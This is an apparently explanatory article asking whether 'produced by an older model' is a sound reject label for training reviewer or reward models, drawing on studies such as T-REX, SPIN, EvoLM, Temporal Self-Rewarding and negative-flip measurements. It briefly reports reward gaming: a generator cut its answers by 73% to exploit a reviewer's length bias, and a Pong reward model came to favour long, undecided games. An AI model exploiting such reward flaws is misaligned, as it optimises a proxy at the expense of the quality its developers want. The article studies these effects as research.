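# Is "produced by an older model" a valid label for "worse output" when training a reviewer?

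## What does it mean to train a reviewer to reject an older model's outputs?

In machine learning, a generator is a model that produces outputs, such as answers to mathematics problems, code or images. A reviewer is a second model that judges those outputs, either by scoring each one or by accepting some and rejecting the rest. Papers also call the reviewer a verifier, critic, discriminator or reward model, depending on the research tradition and how the score is used. A reviewer learns from labeled examples, and good labels are often expensive. One cheap substitute is to label every output from an older version of the generator as a reject.

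### Labels from ground truth

The usual alternative is a correctness label, which records whether an output is right by a standard outside both models, such as a known answer or a unit test (a small program that checks whether code behaves as intended). In an early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a separate reviewer to predict that mark from the problem and the solution. Even these labels contain some errors, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

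At test time, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the reviewer scored highest. This let a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperform a fine-tuned model with 175 billion that answered once. Results improved up to about 400 samples and then declined, probably because a larger search turns up more wrong solutions that the reviewer scores highly. A large generator with a small reviewer did much better than the reverse, which they took as a hint that the reviewer often relies on coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. A reviewer can learn any feature that separates its accepts from its rejects, and this already happens when the labels are about correctness.

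The reviewer's score can also train the generator. In reinforcement learning, each of the generator's outputs receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, separates this direct use from an indirect one, in which the verifier decides which outputs enter the training data. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues trained a reviewer on the correctness of mathematical solutions, froze it, and used its accept-or-reject decision as the generator's only reward. After 300 training steps, the generator's average over four benchmarks had risen from 40.0% to 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for a generator trained from the same starting point on true correctness labels. These gains are too small to establish that the two rewards are equally good. A side experiment showed that the generator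 can also learn the reviewer's flaws. The reviewer's raw score was lower for longer answers, even among equally correct answers to the same problem, and when that score served as the reward, the generator shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps.

### Cross-entropy

Many reviewers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that compares a score s between 0 and 1 with a label t, where t = 1 means accept and t = 0 means reject:

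loss = −[t × log s + (1 − t) × log(1 − s)]

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 if the label is accept and about 2.30 if it is reject, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Now suppose that a reviewer cannot tell the outputs in some group apart, and that 60% of them carry the label accept. The average loss is then lowest at a score of exactly 0.6. Cross-entropy therefore trains a reviewer to estimate the probability of the label, given whatever it can detect in the output, and this holds for any label at all. (Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.)

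### The age label

Li, Li and colleagues needed about 560,000 labelled solutions to prepare their reviewer, and each label depended on a reference answer. Essays and advice have no reference answer. Labelling outputs by the model's age avoids both problems. A developer marks saved outputs from an older generation of the generator as rejects and outputs from the newest generation as accepts. A "generation" can be a released model or a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during a training run.

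Training a reviewer this way is appealing because the developer already knows which model wrote each output, so nobody has to label them, and the method works on tasks that can't be graded automatically. Whenever the generator improves, its slightly earlier outputs also become new rejects, which are presumably better than the previous rejects and so harder to tell from the accepts. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) build some of their training pairs this way in *EvoLM*, using answers that the same model gave 20 to 100 steps apart.

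Renewing the reviewer matters because a reviewer that stays the same can fall behind the generator. Developers often keep it fixed because, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, a fixed reward model gives the generator a stationary objective. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, measured how this can affect training. They trained one model, without any ground truth, both to solve mathematics problems and to review its own candidate answers. In a comparison run, they froze the reviewer. As the generator improved, the frozen reviewer's error rate rose above 0.35, while under joint training the reviewer's error rate fell. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the generator's final success rate on a single attempt was 9.8% with the frozen reviewer and 18.2% with joint training. Its chance of at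 least one success in 16 attempts was 28.8% with the frozen reviewer and 47.0% with joint training.

Image generation shows a similar pattern. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026), the rank correlation between a frozen reviewer's scores and those of a panel of independent scoring models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point.

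These results support updating the reviewer, which is a weaker conclusion than supporting age labels. Chen and Pan also tried refreshing their reviewer over five rounds, using new images that it had labelled itself, and its peak agreement with the outside panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19. Fresh examples were evidently not enough when the labels added no outside information. Freezing the reviewer also isn't always harmful. In the experiment of Li, Li and colleagues, the frozen reviewer ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones about as well after 310 steps as at the start. However, their generator had improved by only about one percentage point, and their reviewer came from a late stage of the same line of training, so it had little room to fall behind the generator.

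### Adversarial training, and what a source label teaches

An age label is a label of origin, and training a model to recognise origin is an older idea, known as adversarial training. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes training two models against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data rather than the generator, and the generator learns to cause errors in those estimates. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains this as using a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two datasets come from the same distribution, as a training signal. In theory, training ends when the generator has reproduced the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample.

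Language models have brought the method back in a form close to the age label. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, train a small student model to imitate a stronger teacher. Their discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and its score is the student's reward. They prove that the ideal score for an answer y to a question x is, up to a constant that depends only on the question,

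log [ P(the accepted source writes y) / P(the rejected source writes y) ]

In their example there are two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time, so A scores higher than B by log 16, or about 2.77. The formula does not include correctness. *TAD* (2026), which applies a similar discriminator to robot control, likewise warns that its reward measures similarity to the teacher, not ground-truth success at the task.

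The formula also describes a reviewer trained on age labels, with the newer generation in the teacher's place and the older one in the student's. The reviewer's ideal score for an answer reflects how much more often the newer generation would write it than the older one. An answer that both write equally often gets a neutral score, whether it is right or wrong. If the generations differ mainly in how often they are right, the score will track correctness fairly well. If the newer generation also uses a particular phrase more often, that phrase will raise the score too.

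In distillation, the developer picks the teacher because it is stronger, and the aim is to imitate it. Using age labels instead also removes this justification, because the accepted outputs usually come from the current generator. A reward based on such a reviewer encourages the generator to move further from its older versions, which improves it only to the extent that the most recent training did.

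### The mixed objective

A developer who has some correctness labels can use both kinds at once. The mixed objective is a weighted sum:

total loss = (1 − λ) × correctness loss + λ × age loss

Each loss is an average cross-entropy, where t = 1 marks a correct output in the correctness loss and an output of the newer generation in the age loss. The mixing weight λ ranges from 0, where the reviewer trains on correctness alone, much as in Cobbe and colleagues, to 1, where it trains on age alone. The two terms need not cover the same outputs, since the correctness term requires ground truth and the age term requires only a record of which generation wrote each output. Much of the appeal of mixing is that we can train the reviewer on a small graded set together with a large ungraded one.

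When the terms cover the same output, they can contradict each other. A correct old output has the target 1 in the correctness loss and 0 in the age loss, and an incorrect new output has the reverse. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a similar objective that avoids this conflict. It combines a correctness check with a discriminator that separates model text from human text. Unlike in a weighted sum, the discriminator's score affects the generator only when an output has passed the check. The model outputs used to train the discriminator have also all passed, so origin never has to stand in for correctness.

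### Three readings of "older means worse"

The phrase "older means worse" can express at least three claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

- **The absolute reading:** every output of the older generation is bad.
- **The paired reading:** on any given question, the older generation's output is worse than the newer one's.
- **The average reading:** over many questions, the older generation's outputs are worse on average.

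A developer typically knows that the average reading holds, since that is what a benchmark measures. Training the reviewer to treat "reject" as it would in a correctness label assumes the absolute reading. The paired reading lies between them and suits a different loss, the Bradley–Terry loss, which *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses for teacher and student answers. The loss is log(1 + exp(score of the rejected answer − score of the accepted answer)). It depends only on the difference between two scores for the same question, so a good old answer can keep a high score as long as the new answer scores higher.

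Suppose an older model is correct 60% of the time and a newer one 80%, and each answers the same 100 questions once. The average reading is true, because the newer model's accuracy is 20 percentage points higher. The absolute reading is false for 60 of the 100 old outputs. Used as a correctness label, the age label is right for the 40 old errors and the 80 new correct answers, and wrong for the 60 old correct answers and the 20 new errors. That makes it right for 120 of the 200 outputs, whereas marking every output "accept" would be right for 140. The age label still carries some information, because outputs labeled "accept" are more likely to be correct than those labeled "reject" (80% against 60%).

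The two percentages do not settle the paired reading, because that depends on whether the two generations fail on the same questions:

| How the errors overlap | Both correct | Only the newer correct | Only the older correct | Neither correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newer generation keeps every old success | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The errors are independent | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| The newer generation loses as many old successes as possible | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

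All three rows are compatible with accuracies of 60% and 80%. In the top row, the newer answer is never worse, but it is better on only 20 questions and ties on the other 80. A pairwise loss still trains the reviewer to rank the newer answer first in every tie, even though both answers are right or both are wrong. The bottom row has fewer ties, but on 20 questions the older answer is better and the label still favors the newer one.

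### Checkpoints and released models

How plausible each of these readings is depends on what "older" means. Two checkpoints from one training run share an architecture, pretraining and most of their behaviour, and differ only in what the training steps between them changed. Two released generations may also differ in size, training data and house style. The quality gap between released models may well be larger, which would make the label more accurate, but the reviewer also has more ways to recognise the older model without judging its answer.

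A newer checkpoint's outputs may not be better even on average, because training does not improve a model at every step or on every measure. Li, Shan and colleagues report an example from one of their baselines, TTRL, an earlier method that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with TTRL raised its single-attempt accuracy over six benchmarks from 31.3% to 32.7%, but lowered its chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 63.3% to 51.3%. A developer who labelled that run's outputs by age would be barely right about single answers, but on harder problems, where success takes several attempts, would often prefer the checkpoint that had lost the ability to find the answer.

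## Which training methods have used model age as a label, and what did they find?

Researchers in simulated robotics used age as a training label several years before the language-model methods described below. They worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Most such methods assume that the agent already behaves almost optimally. An agent that is still learning does not, but if it improves with practice, the order of its attempts is evidence about what it is trying to do.

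### Ranking a robot's attempts by time

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trained a reward model on ranked recordings of an agent's behaviour. Their method, T-REX, scores each state in a recording, sums the scores, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the totals of each pair, with the higher-ranked recording as the accepted one. A new agent then trains by reinforcement learning to maximise the learned reward. If the reward captures what made one poor attempt better than another, the new agent can outperform both, whereas imitation would tie it to the quality of the recordings.

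In most of their experiments, Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by true score. In one, they ranked them by timestamp instead, so that every later recording counted as better than every earlier one. The recordings came from three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, which had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. For each robot, they trained an agent for 500 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps and made one recording per checkpoint. They formed training sets of rising quality, called stages, by taking the worst 9 to 40 recordings. The table compares the distance covered in the best recording of each set with the distance covered by agents trained on the learned rewards.

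| Robot and stage | Best recording | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

With time rankings, the new agent beat the best recording in seven of the eight cases. It beat the agent trained on true rankings in four of them, so using timestamps instead of true rankings did surprisingly little harm. The new agent failed to beat the best recording only on the second Ant stage, where it barely moved. True rankings failed there too, which suggests that the timestamps were only part of the problem. Brown and colleagues write that the time-ranked agents outperformed two imitation methods on every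 stage except that one, but in their results one of those methods also scored higher on the third Hopper stage (12.6 against 11.2).

They don't report how many pairs the timestamps put in the wrong order, but two other experiments suggest how much error the method tolerates. On the first Hopper stage, they randomly swapped neighbouring recordings in the true ranking, and performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. For Atari games, they paid workers to judge which of two recordings was better. In Beam Rider, only 63% of the workers' labels matched the true scores, yet the new agent scored 3,457, against 1,332 for the best recording. In Enduro, 59% matched, and the new agent scored almost nothing. The tolerable error rate evidently depends on the task. For comparison, if the errors in the running example are independent, the age label misorders 12 of the 44 pairs that differ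 in correctness, or 27%.

The timestamps tracked improvement driven by an outside measure of quality, because the agent in the recordings had trained on the true reward. A developer training a reviewer may not have such a measure. If a generator's reward comes from a reviewer that itself learned from age labels, no outside measure ensures that later outputs are better. In the time-ranked experiment, Brown and colleagues also used true scores to select the worst recordings before sorting them by time.

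Even with accurate rankings, the reward model did not always learn what was intended. In Pong, it came to give higher rewards to long games without a decisive win or loss. Brown and colleagues had masked the score display in all the games so that the network could not simply learn to read it.

### Inferring the goal from the direction of change

At the same conference, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, proposed a different way to use a learner's progress. T-REX uses only the order of the attempts. In *Learning from a Learner*, an observer compares successive versions of the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, and looks for a reward that would explain the changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) states this problem formally. The learner's parameters θ change according to an update rule,

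θ at step t + 1 = f(θ at step t, ω)

where ω describes the hidden reward. The observer sees the sequence of policies, with recordings from each, and must find the ω that accounts for every step from one policy to the next. On tasks with both discrete and continuous actions, the observer of Jacq and colleagues could train on the reward it had recovered and then outperform the agent it had watched.

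Their method assumes that the observed policy keeps improving, which is often untrue in real training runs. Later papers replaced this assumption with others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the learner follows a standard gradient rule with a small learning rate that the observer knows. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers two kinds of learner, defined by their long-run behavior. A no-regret learner may do badly early on, but its average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. The other kind converges to a policy that picks an action more often the more reward it brings.

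A learner can meet either of these long-run conditions while getting worse at many individual steps. The assumption has therefore weakened from steady improvement to something like "older is worse on average". These methods can work with a weaker assumption because they fit one reward to the learner's whole history. Unlike training on age labels, this doesn't require treating any particular early action as bad just because it came early.

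### SPIN: earlier answers against reference answers

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) applied a version of the age label to language models. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model already trained on a set of prompts and reference answers. In each iteration, the previous version of the model answers every prompt. The new version learns to score the reference answer above the previous version's answer by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on the two scores. Chen and colleagues considered using the plain difference between the scores as the loss, but training could then lower it without limit by driving the scores of the previous version's answers towards minus infinity. By contrast, the Bradley–Terry loss levels off once the gap is wide.

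Training then pushes the generator towards answers with a high f and penalizes it for moving too far from the previous version. The reviewer and generator are versions of one model, so the new version also writes the rejected answers for the next iteration.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The accepted answer is buses, with a disclaimer about lacking access to current data. The rejected answer, generated by the model's starting version, is cars, with a precise percentage. The labels depend only on where each answer came from, so they would be the same if the rejected answer were the accurate one. Chen and colleagues describe the accepted answers as human-annotated, although this one reads much like a chatbot's.

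The objective provably reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers. In theory, adversarial training stops at the same point. Labels based only on model age have no such fixed target, and their signal fades whenever successive generations write alike. That can happen because the generator has become very good or because its training has stalled.

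Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 prompts from the model's own fine-tuning data. Its average score on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard benchmarks, rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the same data brought no improvement or made the model worse. Rejecting the model's own earlier answers therefore helped, but much of the gain may have come from comparing them with reference answers.

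### EvoLM: the later answer always wins

EvoLM uses no reference answers. Li and colleagues train one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions as the generator and to write a rubric for each question, which lists a few weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A smaller model with frozen weights, Qwen3-1.7B, then acts as the judge and uses the rubric to score each answer from 0 to 1. The rubric writer and the judge together form the reviewer.

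Training alternates between the roles every 50 steps. While the generator trains, the rubric-based scores are its reward. Li and colleagues call their way of building age-labelled pairs for the rubric writer temporal contrast, and it works as follows:

1. A buffer holds up to 2,048 of the generator's past answers, each with its question and the training step that produced it.
2. The current generator answers a question, and the method retrieves an answer from 20 to 100 steps earlier.
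3. The later answer becomes the preferred one, without any check on either.
4. The rubric writer sees only the question and drafts several candidate rubrics.
5. The judge scores both answers under each rubric, and the rubric receives the reward

reward = 0.7 × (score of the later answer − score of the earlier answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the rubric has the required format, otherwise 0)

Training makes a rubric more likely if its reward is above its group's average. The rubric writer is not given the answers, so it cannot simply memorise phrases that identify an older checkpoint. It has to state what a better answer to the particular question would contain. This probably makes EvoLM less vulnerable to stylistic signs of model age than a reviewer that reads the answers directly, although the rubric writer could still learn to write rubrics that favour a format later answers happen to use.

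When both answers are correct, a criterion about correctness scores them the same and earns no reward, so only a criterion about some other difference can earn any. Such ties must be common on easy questions. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the EvoLM variants all finished with about 95% to 96% correct. On a negative flip, where the earlier answer is right and the later one wrong, a rubric that exposes the error loses reward.

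Despite this, the rubrics improved on outside tests. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reviewer ranks preferred answers above worse ones, the same small judge scored 26.2% with the untrained model's rubrics and 46.0% with the trained model's. Some of that gain came from the format term, since a variant without it reached 37.2%. Li and colleagues also compared the rubrics' rankings with rankings based on expert-written rubrics for health and research questions. Agreement rose from 53.0% to 58.4% on health questions and from 57.2% to 59.3% on research questions. The answers in this test came from a different model, DR Tulu-8B, so quirks of EvoLM's own older checkpoints are unlikely to explain the improvement.

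The rubrics suggest how this happened. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model's rubric lists general steps, such as applying the perimeter formula correctly, while the trained model's rubric gives 80% of its weight to whether the answer is 144. The share of criteria that name a specific value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. The model must work out the 144 itself, because the age label doesn't supply it. The label rewards the model for using knowledge it already has, so where that knowledge is wrong, the rubric will be wrong too.

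Li and colleagues compared temporal contrast with two other ways of making pairs. In the inferred-question method, the model guesses which question an answer addresses, then answers the guessed question, and this new answer is labeled as rejected. In the rubric-conditioned method, an answer written with a rubric is labeled as preferred over one written without it. The generator scores in the table are averages over 12 benchmarks.

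| Source of the pairs | Rubric accuracy on RewardBench 2 (%) | Generator average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal contrast, 5 to 20 steps apart | 48.8 | 68.6 |
| Temporal contrast, 20 to 100 steps apart | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| Temporal contrast, 100 to 300 steps apart | 47.1 | 68.9 |
| Inferred question | 48.1 | 68.6 |
| Rubric-conditioned | 48.4 | 68.6 |
| Inferred question and rubric-conditioned | 45.6 | 68.9 |
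| All three sources | 49.3 | 67.8 |
| No rubric training | 26.2 | 67.5 |

EvoLM is inconsistent about its standard configuration. In the method description, the default is all three sources, sampled equally often, but the ablation lists temporal contrast alone as the main setting. According to an appendix, the main run used temporal contrast, and the headline generator score of 69.3% matches the ablation row for temporal contrast alone. If the main run did use only temporal contrast, EvoLM's best-known result depends entirely on age-labelled pairs.

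The advantage over the other sources is small, and Li and colleagues give no error bars. It is concentrated in two benchmarks. Temporal contrast beat inferred-question pairs by 5.9 points on HumanEval+, a coding test, and by 6.7 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, but trailed them by about 0.4 points on average across the other ten. The step gap also seems to matter little. Li and colleagues describe small gaps as a noisy signal, yet the smallest gap produced more accurate rubrics than either of the larger ones.

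In the main setting, temporal contrast had the lowest rubric accuracy of the three single sources and the highest generator score. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy on a fixed benchmark is a poor predictor of how well a reviewer works as a reward. Their more striking example is Skywork, a conventional reward model that scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 but produced a generator averaging only 59.7%. A developer who only wants a better generator may accept that argument. But rubric accuracy is more direct evidence of whether age labels teach a reviewer about quality, and it shows no clear advantage for temporal contrast.

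Li and colleagues justify the label by saying that the generator improves over training, but they never measure how often the later answer in a pair was actually better. Their training prompts included mathematics and code, so they could have estimated the label's accuracy on at least some of the questions.

### Temporal Self-Rewarding: old answers as candidates

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses old answers as rejects, but only after scoring them. It builds on the earlier Self-Rewarding method, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and grades them itself. The highest-graded answer becomes the accept and the lowest-graded the reject. The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a generator without a separate reward model.

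Wang and colleagues found that this process weakens its own training signal. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too. Over four iterations, the gap between the accepted and rejected answers, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. The DPO update shows why that matters. It is proportional to

(1 − σ) × (gradient of log P(accepted answer) − gradient of log P(rejected answer))

where σ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the model learns to prefer the accepted answer. When the two answers are nearly alike, the two gradients nearly cancel and the model learns little from the pair.

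The remedy is to keep a supply of weaker answers. For each prompt, the current model and the initial model write seven answers each, and the current model grades all 14. The accepted answer is the current model's best, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of the 14, whichever model wrote it. A pair enters the training data only if the accepted answer scored higher than the rejected one. In a further step, a temporarily trained "future" model writes answers that can replace the accepted answer if they score higher.

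In the running example, using the old model makes it more likely that the judge has a wrong answer to find. If every question were equally hard and each answer were an independent attempt, which is unrealistic, a model that is correct 80% of the time would produce at least one wrong answer in seven attempts on 79% of questions. The old model, which is correct 60% of the time, would do so on 97%. A perfect judge could therefore find an error among the old answers almost every time, whereas labeling a random old answer as wrong because of its age would be right only 40% of the time. The judge in this method is far from perfect, since it is the model under training, but it can at least avoid marking a correct old answer as wrong.

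Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. Each row gives the method's best iteration. SPIN-Fair is their variant of SPIN that picks the lowest-graded of several rejected candidates.

| Method | Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
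| Starting model | none | none | 5.96 |
| SPIN | reference | the model's own, not graded | 6.83 |
| SPIN-Fair | reference | the model's own lowest-graded | 7.20 |
| Self-Rewarding | current model's best | current model's worst | 19.69 |
| Temporal, past model only | current model's best | worst of initial and current models | 29.06 |
| Temporal, past and future models | best of current and future models | worst of initial and current models | 29.44 |

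Adding the initial model's answers as potential rejects raised the win rate from 19.69% to 29.06%, which is nearly all of the full method's gain over Self-Rewarding. With the full method, the length-corrected win rate also rose, from 19.92% to 27.94%, so longer answers alone do not explain the gain.

The grading's contribution is harder to determine. The closest test is the comparison between SPIN and SPIN-Fair, where choosing the rejected answer by grade added only 0.37 points. But both methods also depended on reference answers that apparently offered this model little to learn from, and SPIN's first three iterations scored below the starting model. Wang and colleagues ran SPIN on a different model from Chen and colleagues, with about 5,000 prompts per iteration instead of 50,000, so its poor results may not generalise. They did not include a version of their own method in which every old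 answer loses automatically, which would have tested the age label directly.

The benefit also varied by model. With Qwen2.5 7B, the win rate rose from 18.14% under Self-Rewarding to 35.90%, but with Llama 3.1 70B it rose only from 32.91% to 33.66%. On tasks with definite answers, the gains were smaller than the win rates suggest. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.3% on GSM8K and from 23.8% to 26.2% on the coding test HumanEval.

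### From age comparisons to a mixed reviewer

T-REX and EvoLM give the best evidence that age can be a useful signal on average, at least between checkpoints of a single training run. Both learn from comparisons, as do SPIN and Temporal Self-Rewarding. None of these experiments tested the mixed objective's harsher age term, which marks each old output as a reject without comparing it to another output. Their successes therefore support the claim that older outputs are worse on average or in paired comparisons, but not that every older output should be rejected.

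These studies also don't show what happens when one reviewer learns from both age and correctness. EvoLM comes closest to comparing the two, because one of its baselines, RLCER, trains a rubric writer with the help of correctness checks. EvoLM's rubrics scored 46.0% on RewardBench 2 and RLCER's scored 45.0%, while their generators averaged 69.3% and 66.7%. This is weak evidence that age labels can compete with correctness labels, because RLCER trained only on mathematics problems while EvoLM used a broad mix of prompts. Li and colleagues didn't combine the two signals either. They could have tested whether age still added anything by replacing the age label with a correctness check wherever the mathematics and code prompts allowed one.

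## How often is the older model's output correct, or better than the newer one's?

T-REX and EvoLM show that age labels can be useful, but neither measured how often the older output was better. Other researchers have counted such cases, mostly because they worried that updates would break something users rely on. Their figures allow an estimate of how often an age label is wrong.

### The arithmetic of the label's error

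If "reject" means that an output is bad, the label's error rate on old outputs equals the older model's accuracy (60% in the running example), regardless of how accurate the newer model is. The error rate also rises as the generator improves. When a model that is correct 90% of the time becomes the older model, the label will be wrong on 90% of its outputs.

The label works better as a comparison between two answers to the same question. If errors are independent, 44 of every 100 pairs differ in correctness, and the label is correct for 32 of those 44, or 73%. The other 56 pairs are ties.

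That figure depends heavily on how much the newer model improved. If the older model is correct 78% of the time instead of 60%, and the newer one is still correct 80% of the time, the newer alone is right on 0.80 × 0.22 = 17.6% of questions and the older alone on 0.78 × 0.20 = 15.6%. Two thirds of all pairs are then ties, and the label is right in 53% of the rest, barely better than chance.

The same calculation works without assuming independence. Let f be the share of questions that only the older model gets right, and g the newer model's gain in accuracy. The newer model alone must then be right on a share f + g, and

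share of differing pairs that the label gets right = (f + g) / (2f + g)

When g is zero, the label is right in half of differing pairs, whatever the value of f. For it to be right in at least 90% of them, f can be at most one eighth of g. In the running example, accuracy rises by 20 points, so the newer model could lose at most 2.5 of the older model's correct answers per 100 questions.

### Negative flips

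The f in the formula above is the negative flip rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for image classifiers as the share of all test images that are negative flips.

Negative flips, where the older model is right and the newer one is wrong, occurred even when the newer model was no more accurate. Two ResNet-18 networks trained separately on the same images had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, yet 6.44% of the test images were negative flips from the first to the second. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 lowered the error rate to 25.85% but still produced 4.89% negative flips. Among images that only one of the two models classified correctly, an age label would be right about 65% of the time for that upgrade and about half the time for the retrained ResNet-18.

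Yan and colleagues also compared the flips with the number expected if the two models' errors were independent. The retrained ResNet-18 produced 30% of that number and the upgrade to ResNet-50 produced 27%. Models tend to fail on the same images, so assuming independence overstates how often the older model is better.

This overlap makes an age label more accurate when the two models differ in correctness, but it also makes those differences rarer. Suppose that flips in the running example occur at half the independent rate. The older model alone is then right on 6% of questions and the newer alone on 26%, so the label is right in 81% of differing pairs instead of 73%. But ties rise from 56% to 68%, and in a tie the two outputs are equally correct, so the label gives the reviewer no valid information about correctness. When the accuracies are 78% and 80%, the same overlap raises the label's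 accuracy in differing pairs only from 53% to 56%.

Language models show a similar pattern. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (*MUSCLE*, 2024) trained successive versions of several open models on the same tasks and counted negative flips, which are questions the older version answered correctly and the newer one got wrong. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 raised accuracy from 32.4% to 69.8%, and 2.5% of questions were negative flips. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, and 10.3% were negative flips. Among questions that only one version answered correctly, labeling the older version's answer as worse would be right 94% of the time for the Phi update and 50% for the Llama update.

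Echterhoff and colleagues conclude that smaller gains bring more negative flips. This is partly because a weak model has few correct answers to lose. On GSM8K, Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems, so its successor could produce at most 3.4% negative flips. The successor produced 2.0%, losing 59% of Phi 1's correct answers. Llama 2 produced far more negative flips, 8.5%, but lost only 35% of Llama 1's correct answers.

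Comparing flip rates across papers therefore requires care, because the papers divide by different totals. In the running example, 12 flips per 100 questions is a rate of 12% for Yan and colleagues and for Echterhoff and colleagues, who divide by all questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the 60 questions that the older model got right, which gives 20%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) also reports flips as a share of the newer model's errors, which gives 60% for the 20 errors in the example. In that paper, moving a language parser to a larger pretrained model raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point, and flips made up about 25% to 29% of the newer model's errors.

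A developer can reduce negative flips while training the newer model. Yan and colleagues' method penalizes the newer model for departing from the older model's outputs, with six times the weight on examples the older model got right. For the retrained ResNet-18, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate. It would make an age label little more accurate there, since neither network is better. MUSCLE applies a related method to language models. For the Llama update on HellaSwag, it cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised the newer model's accuracy to 79.5%. The label's accuracy on differing pairs would rise from 50% to 68%, though mostly because the newer model had become better.

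### Flip rates between released language models

Sheng and Lu give the most detailed recent counts. They studied six updates of open models on six benchmarks: two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two sets of math problems (GSM8K and MATH) and two coding tests (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model answered each question once by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so repeating the test gives the same answer. Five of the updates are between models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with broadly comparable abilities. The sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, is a much larger jump that they treat as a boundary case.

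The table shows, for those five updates, the percentage of the older model's correct answers that the newer model got wrong.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
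| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

The code figures come from small samples. On MBPP there were 17 to 40 flips among the 121 to 296 problems that the older model had solved, and on HumanEval only 10 to 17 flips per update. The GPQA figures probably reflect a lot of luck, since the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that guesses right once will often guess wrong the next time. But a flip caused by luck makes the age label just as wrong as one caused by a real loss of ability, because the label applies to the output and not to the skill behind it.

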